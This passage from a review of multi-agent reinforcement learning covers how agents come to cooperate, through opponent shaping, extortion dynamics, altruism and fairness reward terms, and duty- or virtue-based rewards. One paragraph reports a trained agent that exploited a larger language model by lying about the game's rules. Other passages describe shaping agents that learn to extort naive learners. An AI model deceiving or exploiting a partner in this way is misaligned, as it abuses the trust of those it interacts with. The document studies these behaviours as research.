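| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the greedy agent followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers instead trained greedy agents on their own rewards and cooperators on the sum of both agents' rewards. Two cooperators paired with each other got 49.9 each, more than two Advantage Alignment agents did, but greedy agents took most of the value from them. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the benefits of trust but lost very little to greedy agents. They also exploited the cooperators to some extent.

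A harder test is to train a new agent specifically to beat a fixed one. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit its partner. It sometimes lied about the rules, claiming, for instance, that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

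When Piche and colleagues removed the added term by setting β to 0, every run ended in greedy play. Even with the term, two of the eight runs did. The method also requires the other agent's advantages during training, though the finished agent does not need them.

### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why LOLA succeeds. An agent that can influence a naive learner learns to extort it. When two such extorters then train against each other, each does best by cooperating more in response to the other's demands, so both become cooperative. LOLA agents are in effect still playing against an extorter, because each predicts only a short stretch of naive learning from the other's current policy. When the agents looked many steps ahead, this was no longer the case, and they tried to extort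 each other and both did badly.

In these experiments, agents that could shape each other learned to cooperate only if the group also contained naive learners. Without naive learners, they remained in mutual defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether one kind of agent could be both naive learner and shaper. Their agents use sequence models, which can adapt to earlier events in a match without changing their parameters, so within a match each agent behaves like a naive learner. Between matches, training changes the agent's parameters, and it can learn to take advantage of how other agents adapt.

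Each agent played matches of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against simple agents. The simple agents had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it faced. Under these conditions, two learning algorithms both led to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the match who its partner was, including the exact probabilities if the partner was a simple agent. In the other, they removed the simple agents, so that learning agents met only each other. Both versions ended in mutual defection. This suggests that uncertainty about the partner is important, because an agent that already knows whom it faces doesn't need to work this out during the match, so its partner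 has no such learning to influence.

To trace the mechanism, the researchers reproduced it in stages. Agents trained only against the simple agents learned to work out a partner's strategy and adapt to it within a match. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the most profitable response to unequal treatment. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the match, training reinforced the change, and both ended up cooperating.

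Two fixed extorters would have stayed at mutual defection. These agents escaped it because each could still adapt to the other's demands and both had similar power to make them. If only one agent can shape the other, the outcome can be very different.

### Shaping for exploitation and for cooperation

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, gave only one of two language-model agents the means to shape the other's learning. Both used a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The naive learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes and had a summary of past moves in its prompt, so it could learn how its conduct affected the naive learner's training.

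In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners each got 1 per round from mutual defection. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The learner fared worse than a victim of the extortion that Press and Dyson described, who can still get at least the mutual-defection payoff by responding well. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

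The same method had a different effect in the Stag Hunt. Most pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30 each. With a shaper, both agents hunted stags and got 3.96 each. The shaper gave no more weight to the other agent's reward than before, but in this game it could not do better than mutual cooperation. To get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome.

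Other systems that cooperate through shaping also have some concern for the partner built in. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce the learning rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Once deployed, their agent learns only from its own experience, and it ranked first in self-play among the methods they compared. But when it played itself during training, they credited each side with the average of both sides' results, so its good self-play is weak evidence about what purely selfish agents will do.

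### Reciprocity or a balance of threats

The cooperation that Weis and colleagues observed grew out of extortion, though that may be too strong a word for what Press and Dyson described. In the standard game, the victim gets 2.43, more than the 2 it would get if nobody cooperated, and the extorter threatens only to withhold its own cooperation. This is closer to a hard bargain than to robbery. Someone who thinks each agent is entitled to the 3 from mutual cooperation will still call it unjust. The naive learner that got 0.10 has a stronger complaint, because it did worse than it would have under mutual defection.

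Thomas Hobbes would probably have found the account complete. In *Leviathan* (1651), people have reason to keep the peace because each is vulnerable to the others, and they can rely on agreements only when breaking them would leave the breaker worse off. On this view, reciprocity is a balance of threats, and an agent that cooperates because it would lose more by defecting does all that reason requires. Hobbes did not expect private threats to be enough, however, so he argued for a sovereign. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate without one, but in an unusually safe environment, where no agent can disable another or leave.

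In David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), two farmers whose corn ripens at different times can learn to help each other without any real kindness, because each expects the help to be returned. Hume thought people then come to approve of such conventions through sympathy with everyone who benefits from them, and feel obliged to keep them even when they would gain by breaking them. The reinforcement learning experiments model how the farmers learn to exchange help. Their closest equivalent to the approval and obligation that follow is a trained policy that reciprocates out of habit, without recalculating whether the agent benefits, but the agent following it does not approve of the convention or of anything else.

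Others hold that reciprocity requires good will. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that gratitude and resentment respond to the attitudes that other people's actions show towards us, not just to the benefit or harm. If someone steps on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it on purpose, but I will not resent it in the same way. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment cannot draw this distinction from its record of past advantages. A mistake and a betrayal that do the agent the same harm lower the record equally, and a gift raises it no more than a windfall of the same size.

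A defender of these agents could reply that we cannot observe good will directly in people either, and that we judge it by how they treat someone they could safely exploit. By that test, the results are mixed. Piche and colleagues' agents cooperated with unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but took more than an equal share from them in the other two games. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may have cooperated only because they had trained against themselves and their earlier versions, and so never learned that some partners do not retaliate. Weis and colleagues trained their agents to find the best reply to an unfamiliar partner. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, which is hard to see as good will, however well two such agents treat each other.

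### When retaliation is no longer possible

A balance of threats should break down when one of the threats disappears, and there is some direct evidence that it does. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained against naive learners encouraged cooperation early in a series of games and exploited it towards the end, when there was little learning left to influence. The threat also stops working if both sides know which round is the last, or if the agents become so unlikely to meet again that γ falls below the threshold for cooperation.

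An agent that has stopped learning can still retaliate. Piche and colleagues' fixed agents continued to punish greedy behaviour, which is why new agents learned to cooperate with them. Losing the ability to defect is more serious. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have long cooperated, and one can now only cooperate. If the other agent's policy is fixed, it keeps cooperating, because tit-for-tat cooperates with any partner that does. If it is still learning from its own reward, it can learn that always defecting now earns more, as it does against any unconditional cooperator. The agent that can only cooperate is therefore safer with a partner that has stopped learning.

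This seems to be the clearest difference between the model and reciprocity as most people understand it. If a neighbour helped me for years and is now too ill to help or harm me, I still owe them help, and many people would think this obligation more pressing than before. A Hobbesian can say that I should help them to protect my reputation with third parties, and a Humean can say that by now I disapprove of ingratitude, including my own. An agent that learns only from how its partner can affect its reward has neither reason. It has even less reason to spare those who could never retaliate, because there was never a balance of threats between them.

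## Altruism and fairness as terms in the reward

A designer can give an agent a reason to spare those who cannot retaliate by counting their payoffs in its reward. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is

own payoff + w × the other agent's payoff

The altruism weight w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that counts both payoffs equally. Other designs penalise an agent when payoffs are unequal, or have it maximise a measure of the whole group's welfare. Each has produced cooperation in experiments, but they differ in whom an agent should cooperate with and which outcomes count as fair.

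### How much altruism cooperation takes

Against a cooperator, an altruistic agent gets R + wR for cooperating and T + wS for defecting. It prefers to cooperate if

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

which is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 in the standard game. Against a defector, it gets S + wT for cooperating and P + wP for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if

w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

which is (2 − 1)/(4 − 2), again 1/2. The thresholds coincide because cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other 2 whatever the other does. Below 1/2 the agent always prefers to defect, and above 1/2 it always prefers to cooperate. No weight makes it cooperate with cooperators while refusing defectors.

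The altruism that secures cooperation also makes the agent exploitable. If the agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of w = 0.6, its reward against a defector is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 for cooperating and 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 for defecting. It will therefore cooperate in every round, receiving a payoff of 1 while its partner receives 4. Further learning will not change this, because cooperating gives it a higher reward than mutual defection.

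Other payoffs separate the two thresholds, sometimes in the wrong order. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), an agent needs a weight of 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. An agent with w = 0.5 would exploit cooperators and let defectors exploit it. This is a perverse way to treat other people, though it makes some sense as charity, because giving up 1 point gains a defector 4, while giving up 2 gains a cooperator only 3.

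*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets three goals for an agent: sustaining cooperation, resisting exploitation, and drawing cooperation out of a partner that would otherwise defect. A fixed weight above 1/2 achieves only the first, because it makes the agent cooperate unconditionally.

### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff with its logarithm, so that an agent's reward is

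log(own payoff) + w × log(other's payoff)

On a logarithmic scale, a rise in payoff from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4. With w = 1, every agent tries to maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is the same as maximising the product of the payoffs. Engineers call this objective proportional fairness and first used it to share capacity on telecommunications networks.

An agent with this reward prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if (1 + w) log R ≥ log T + w log S, or

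w ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

In the standard game this threshold is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. Xu and colleagues derive only this one, but the same steps give a threshold of log(P/S)/log(T/P) for cooperating with a defector, which is log 2/log 2 = 1. When the weight on the other's payoff is between 0.26 and 1, the agent prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Cooperating with a defector would halve the agent's own payoff and double the other's, so an agent that gives the other less weight than itself will defect.

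This protection makes cooperation less robust. Two agents that each prefer to match their partner are in a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so they can still keep defecting. Two agents with w = 0.6 on the ordinary scale avoid this because each prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes a trade-off of this kind, between exploitability and the robustness of cooperation, as the most fundamental limitation remaining in its own approach.

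The logarithmic thresholds also depend on where the designer sets the zero of the payoff scale. Adding a constant to all four payoffs changes nothing about who gains what from whom, and on the ordinary scale both thresholds stay at 1/2. On the logarithmic scale they move:

| Added to every payoff | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
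| −0.9 | 0.13 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Adding a large constant to every payoff makes each change proportionally small, so the logarithmic scale behaves almost like the ordinary one. Setting zero just below the worst payoff makes the agent very hard to exploit. Xu and colleagues assume in their analysis that all payoffs are positive, yet their general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff before taking logarithms. In the standard game this turns the payoff of 1 into 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any weight above 0 would then make the agent cooperate with a cooperator, and no weight would make it cooperate with a defector. When payoffs are amounts of something, such as apples or bandwidth, zero naturally means having none. The numbers in a Prisoner's Dilemma usually have no natural zero, so a seemingly minor choice about where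 to put it can determine whether the agent is easy to exploit.

### Envy and guilt

An agent can also care about the gap between payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments reject unfair offers and share money with strangers. For agent i in a group of N,

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (a/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (b/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

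where the sums run over all the other agents j. The weight a penalises the agent for having less than others (envy), and b penalises it for having more (guilt). In the standard game, a guilty agent that exploits a cooperator gets 4 − 3b, so it prefers to cooperate if b is at least 1/3. Cooperating with a defector brings it 1 − 3a, which is always less than the 2 it gets for defecting. Inequity aversion thus discriminates between cooperators and defectors without logarithms, and adding a constant to every payoff makes no difference, because the gaps stay the same.

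In 2018, Hughes and colleagues applied this formula to groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents in these games rarely collect apples at the same moment, so comparing rewards at each step would produce meaningless gaps. They instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total.

When all five agents in a Cleanup group had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than selfish learners did. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, since that produces apples for others to eat. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider lowers the reward for free riding without raising the reward for cleaning.

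The pattern reversed in Harvest, where guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined agents that took too many apples, and those agents learned to take fewer. The group preserved its apples but lost a lot to the fines.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. A learner has trouble connecting the apple it took with a loss that comes much later, whereas guilt or a fine is immediate. These agents may therefore have cooperated largely because the extra term made the long-term consequences of their actions easier to learn. A well-timed penalty unrelated to equality could have had some of the same effect.

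Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, since guilt led to cooperation only when a large share of the group had it. The calculation for the standard game does not predict this, but in a larger group a selfish agent can benefit, without helping, from the cleaning that guilty agents do for one another.

The benefit of envy in Harvest also seems fragile. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents in a similar game with the same fines, and the group's total averaged −1,935. They explain that such agents either nearly stop harvesting or fire at one another, because each can see at every step who is ahead.

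### Lazy agents

A designer might try to remove inequality by giving every agent the group's total reward. An agent can then gain only when the group does. But groups trained this way often do badly, because each agent gets credit for apples that others collected, whatever it was doing at the time, and so struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. Hughes and colleagues note that this gets worse as the group grows. Some agents learn to do very little, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

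Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup. When all seven maximised the sum of the group's rewards, only two learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The group's consumption levelled off near 40 apples per episode, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. When the agents instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of those rewards, the group ate about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

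Agents with the fairness goal gathered more apples only because those with the utilitarian goal failed to find the policy that maximises the number of apples. No policy can yield more than that one. The logarithm helps because it divides each agent's influence on learning by that agent's expected total, which reduces the noise from other agents' success. In a further comparison, groups with w = 0.7 ate the most and groups with w = 1 did worst on both total and equality, although even their Gini coefficients stayed between 0.05 and 0.2. An agent that gives its own reward extra weight can tell more easily what it did to earn it. With w = 0.2, agents coordinated less on cleaning and the total fell.

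Much the same team tested this explanation, in effect, by moving to better learning algorithms. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have agents update their policies one at a time, each taking account of the changes already made. They also generalise the objective. The group maximises the sum of

x^(1 − α)/(1 − α)

over its members, where x is a member's expected total and α (unrelated to the learning rate) sets the concern for the worse off. At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and at α = 1 the logarithm takes its place. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off member counts, an objective the researchers call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. In the standard game, where the plain sum favours exploitation over mutual defection, proportional fairness ranks them equally, because both products are 4, and any α above 1 favours mutual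 defection.

Maximising the sum failed less badly with the new algorithms. Agents trained on the fair objectives ate slightly more apples than those trained on the sum in Harvest and had a minimal advantage in Cleanup, and they generally divided the apples more evenly. This supports the idea that the earlier gain in production came mostly from easier learning. Training became unstable above α = 1, where the worst-off agent dominates the objective and the others have little useful to learn from if it fails to explore. The method also requires positive rewards, so the researchers add a constant to each agent's expected total, which again raises the question of where to set the zero point.

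### Mixed populations

All the agents in these groups had the same preferences. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences, using Social Value Orientation, a measure from social psychology. It represents the ratio between the other agents' average reward and an agent's own as an angle. At 0° the agent has all the reward, at 45° it has as much as the average of the others, and at 90° the others have all of it. Each agent has its own target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target.

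The researchers trained populations of thirty agents and drew five at random for each episode. In addition to Cleanup, they used HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The groups' average total rewards were:

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 6 |
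| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, and a strongly altruistic mixture did best in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues were surprised that the uniform altruists also had some of the least equal results, with most of the reward going to a few agents. The agents in such a group cannot all achieve the aim of leaving all the reward to others, because some of them must receive it. Some agents in these groups took on cleaning or other prosocial work permanently, whoever they were playing with. The researchers see this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, because such agents have stopped learning to respond to the situation.

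It is hard to tell how much of the result in Cleanup comes from diversity. The mixed population averaging 75° differs from the uniform altruists in both its average and its variety, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare it with. Some of the result may come from a modest amount of self-interest, which also seems to have helped at w = 0.7. The only direct comparison is between the two populations at 45°, where the mixed one did better in both games, but by less than the typical variation between mixed populations.

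Another way to combine motives is to put them in the same agent. The utility in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* is

(s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where s is the weight on the agent's own expected future return and ρ controls the concern for equality. The formula gives a weighted sum at ρ = 1, although the paper's text puts indifference to inequality at ρ = 0. It ranks outcomes just as a weighted α-fair objective with α = 1 − ρ would. In a difficult version of Cleanup with two agents, where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents did substantial cleaning in nine runs out of ten. Inequity-averse agents managed this in two runs, and agents that were selfish or shared their reward never did.

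The weight s on an agent's own reward was 0.3, so its partner's reward counted more than twice as much as its own. Greater altruism increased cleaning, but equality of both reward and labour collapsed when s became very small. Lowering ρ made reward and labour more equal without changing total cleaning much. The concern for equality had much less effect in Harvest, where selfish agents already scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality because they stripped the orchard together.

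### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

In nearly all these experiments, agents can observe one another's rewards, which people cannot do. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see what the others do but not what they receive. The agent learns from its own experience to predict its own reward, then applies what it has learned to another agent's situation to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. It uses this estimate in one of the usual formulas for altruism or inequity aversion.

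In Cleanup with five agents, estimating other agents' rewards sometimes worked better than knowing the true ones. Altruists with access to true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got roughly a fifth of the apples.

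The advantage came from also estimating each agent's future rewards. Judged by past rewards, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With true past rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents avoided the penalty by not eating at all. Adding the estimate restored cooperation, but when agents could see only part of the map, they misjudged each other's future rewards, which made cooperation collapse.

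Imagining oneself in another's place works well if the other has the same tastes. Mohamed and colleagues also ran Cleanup with two agents that received 2 for each apple while the other three received 1. Under every method, the two agents ate about as many apples as the others and so ended up with about twice the reward. Whether this is unfair depends on what the higher reward represents.

### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

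Doubling a single agent's reward does not change which policy is best for it, nor does adding the same constant at every step of an endless task. The size of its reward is therefore partly a matter of convention. When a formula combines the rewards of several agents, these conventions can determine what each agent gets.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 12 apples to divide, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. The table shows the division that each objective favours and what happens if the designer changes only A's reward.

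| | Largest sum | Smallest difference | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | any division | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| A's reward doubled | A 12, B 0 | A 4, B 8 | A 6, B 6 |
| 6 added to A's reward | any division | A 3, B 9 | A 3, B 9 |

Doubling one agent's rewards doubles every product of the agents' rewards, so the ranking of outcomes by product stays the same, while rankings by sum or difference can change. Adding a constant to one agent's rewards preserves only the ranking by sum. Both results are awkward for inequity aversion, which depends on the difference between two rewards and so makes sense only if they are already in the same units.

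John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining makes the product immune to both changes by measuring each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement. This replaces an arbitrary zero with a meaningful one, but it also builds bargaining power into the result, because a side with a better alternative to agreement starts from a higher baseline and ends up with more.

Immunity to rescaling is an advantage only if the scale carries no information. A should not get more apples if its reward doubled because a programmer changed the units. But if the reward doubled because A is starving, a formula that still gives A six apples does not account for A's greater need. A's behaviour cannot show which of these happened, because A would pursue the same policy either way. Lionel Robbins made a similar argument about people in the 1930s. He held that observation can never show whether one person gets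 more satisfaction than another, and that economists who add satisfactions together are relying on a value judgement. A designer who writes the rewards makes this judgement for the agents, often without noticing.

The games built for *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) include a version of Harvest in which five agents received 1.5 for each apple and five received 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so large that the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With a 45° target for Social Value Orientation, the low-reward agents used their beams selectively against the high-reward ones because this narrowed the gap. Both formulas treated a gap caused by unequal rewards per apple as if the agents' conduct had caused it.

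Their remedy is to rescale each agent's reward to its own range, from 0 for the worst it has experienced to 1 for the best, before comparing it with other agents' rewards. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three. Comparing the sentences directly would make the betrayer look like the injured party. On the rescaled measure, the betrayer gets 1 and the partner gets 0, while two prisoners who both stay silent get 0.67 each. With this change and two others, both groups in Harvest cooperated, and the targeted attacks stopped.

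The rescaled measure is unaffected by doubling or by added constants, but it also treats every difference between the agents' ranges as irrelevant to fairness. An agent with a range of 0 to 10 and another with a range of 0 to 30 count as equal when they have 5 and 15. Ignoring such differences seems reasonable for the prisoners if the previous conviction was just, but much less so for workers who receive a third as much for the same apple. Because each agent's range comes from its own experience, a deprived agent can even score higher than a better-off one. An agent that has had nothing all day and then eats one apple is at the top of its range and scores 1, while an agent whose running total has slipped from 10 to 8 scores 0.8.

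### Equality without fairness

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, reward agents for high average use of a resource and penalise each agent for being above or below the average. They prove that if every agent maximises this reward and the resource is fully used, all get equal shares. In one test, four agents shared a machine that only one could use at a time. When they learned selfishly, one agent got 88% of the machine's time and another got none. Equal turns would be a clear improvement, but may still be unfair if one agent's job is urgent and another's can wait. The reward cannot represent this because it includes only what agents have received, not what they need.

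Penalising a gap can also make people worse off without helping anyone. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples, and envious agents pressed it even though they got none of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality is good in itself, blinding the sighted would be in one respect an improvement in a world where some people are blind. Proportional fairness and the α-fair objectives escape the objection because they always rise when one member gains and nobody loses. They give more weight to gains for the worse off, which Parfit called the priority view, and do not treat the gap itself as bad. They seem the most defensible of the formulas here for that reason.

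These reward terms still leave out desert. If all five agents in Cleanup eat the same number of apples but two of them did all the cleaning, the result is perfectly fair by every formula based on apples. Many people would say the cleaners deserved more. The better experiments report how evenly agents shared both the work and the apples, but the rewards used to train the agents depended only on the apples. Rewards that measure equality directly, such as that of the equality-seeking agent Tennant and colleagues trained, also leave out desert.

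Both objectives also leave out consent. Xu and colleagues criticise the utilitarian sum for implying that a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger whose life it would save, and offer proportional fairness as the alternative. But suppose the donor's welfare would fall from 10 to 8 and the recipient's would rise from 1 to 9. The sum would rise from 11 to 17, and the product, which proportional fairness maximises, would rise from 10 to 72, so the transplant improves both. If the donor's reward includes the recipient's welfare with weight w, donating increases that reward once w exceeds 0.25 on the ordinary scale, or about 0.10 on the logarithmic scale used in proportional fairness. Proportional fairness therefore favours the transplant even for a less altruistic donor, because the recipient is so badly off. Taking the kidney is wrong because it belongs to the donor, who has not agreed,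 and neither objective includes that fact.

A designer could add some of what these models lack by subtracting the effort of cleaning from the cleaner's payoff, or by giving urgent jobs more weight. Demir and colleagues already let concern for others vary between agents, so that those with more influence on the environment face a stricter standard. With such adjustments, the formula would reflect desert and need as accurately as the designer had measured them, but most of the moral theory would be in the measurements.

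Consent is harder to add in this way. If one agent ends up with eight apples and another with four, the second may have given two away or the first may have stolen them. Effort, need and final payoffs could be identical in both cases. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no rule about the pattern of holdings can be a complete account of justice, because free exchanges will upset any pattern. To distinguish the gift from the theft, the reward would have to depend on what the agents did and agreed to earlier. Similarly, to distinguish a fair lottery from an unfair one, it would have to depend on the chances each agent had.

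## Duty and virtue written as reward functions

A reward can depend on how an agent treats others as well as on what everyone receives. In the 2023 study that supplies the standard game, Tennant and colleagues wrote reward formulas of both kinds, covering utilitarianism, deontology (theories that base morality on duties or rules) and virtue ethics. They paired agents trained on these rewards with one another and with a selfish learner. Some results follow from the moral formulas, but others come from gaps in them or from how the agents learned.

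### The five rewards

In each round, an agent receives one of these rewards in place of its game payoff:

| Agent | Moral reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | own payoff + other's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs) / (sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
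| Mixed | β × equality reward + (1 − β) × kindness reward, with the kindness bonus reduced from 5 to 1 |

The last three are meant to represent virtues. With β = 0.5, the standard game gives the following rewards. (The deontological reward is missing because it depends on the previous round.)

| Outcome | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
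| Agent cooperates, other defects | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Tennant and colleagues trained every pairing of the six types, including the selfish one, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and gradually decreasing randomness, and played 10,000 rounds. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times and recorded what the agents did in the final round.

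### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Of the five moral types, only the equality agent ever defected. In every run, the other four cooperated with one another, and the selfish learner exploited them.

The utilitarian agent lets a defector exploit it because its altruism weight of 1 is above the threshold of 1/2, so it prefers 1 + 4 to 2 + 2. Utilitarianism does not require this. Refusing to cooperate lowers the total from 5 to 4 per round, but if refusal taught the selfish agent to cooperate from then on, the total would rise to 6. With γ = 0.9, up to six rounds of refusal would be worth it. A Q-learner treats the other agent as part of its environment, so it cannot plan to change that agent's behaviour by refusing.

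The lesson would probably have failed here anyway. Tennant and colleagues also trained their agents against fixed strategies, and the selfish agent ended up defecting in every run, even against tit-for-tat, where its best reply was to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners did learn to play optimally against tit-for-tat, so the selfish agent may have needed more than 10,000 rounds.

The kindness agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating whatever the other agent does, so it has no reason to protect itself. The mixed agent behaved almost identically. Against a defector, its concern for equality favours defecting by 0.6, but its kindness bonus favours cooperating by 1, so equal weights do not give the two virtues equal influence. By this arithmetic, it should start to defect against defectors once β, the weight on equality, exceeds 0.625, but in the experiments only values above 0.8 protected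 it. Early in training, when its partner still chooses at random, cooperating brings the higher reward at any β below 1, and the agent may have had too little time to unlearn this.

The equality agent gets its highest reward when it matches its partner, whether both cooperate or both defect. It defected against the selfish learner in every run, so its game payoff was 2 per round, while the other moral agents got 1. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although this lowered its reward from 1 to 0.4.

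That last result comes from slow learning. Against a partner that chooses at random, the equality agent averages 0.7 whether it cooperates or defects, so it learns almost nothing from its early experience. A utilitarian agent averages 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting from the start. In the original experiments, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards did, but when Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent cooperated fully with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents.

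### What the duty leaves open

The deontological agent has a duty not to defect against an agent that has just cooperated. This rule does not restrict how an agent responds to defection, so it does not require an agent to let itself be exploited. Tit-for-tat, for example, never breaks the rule.

The learner cannot fill this gap from experience. Its table starts at 0, and its rewards are never positive. Cooperating never brings a fine, so the entry for cooperating stays at 0 in every state. Defecting brings no fine if the other agent has just defected, so the entry for defecting also stays at 0 there, however long the training lasts. In that case, the agent's choice depends entirely on how the program breaks ties.

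In the experiments, the deontological agent defected in half the runs against a fixed strategy of always defecting, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to its freedom to act randomly towards a defector. Yet it cooperated in every run against a selfish learner that also came to defect all the time. The agent's reward for cooperating and defecting is tied in both cases, and the paper does not explain the difference. Its complete exploitation by the selfish learner is therefore weak evidence about duty, even about this particular duty.

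Rules about an agent's own actions had one practical advantage. When the researchers held randomness at a constant 5% instead of letting it fade, pairs of utilitarian agents settled early on whichever outcome they happened to encounter, and reached each of the four outcomes in about a quarter of runs. Pairs of kindness or deontological agents still learned to cooperate. A utilitarian agent has to learn what its actions lead to, whereas the kindness agent gets the same bonus every time it cooperates.

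### The other two games

The selfish agent appears less exploitative in the other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it reached mutual cooperation with the four reliably cooperative types in over 40% of runs and exploited them in most of the rest. In the Stag Hunt, it cooperated with them in over 55% of runs and exploited them in up to 43%.

Both results are odd. The best reply to a constant cooperator is to defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, each of which earns 5 instead of 4. The selfish agent learned these replies against a fixed cooperator. A learning partner, however, starts by choosing at random, and against random play both actions average 3 in both games. The selfish agent's roughly even split between cooperating and defecting against a learner seems to be left over from that early tie. If so, its apparent restraint in the Volunteer's Dilemma and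 its exploitation in the Stag Hunt are both errors.

### Choosing partners

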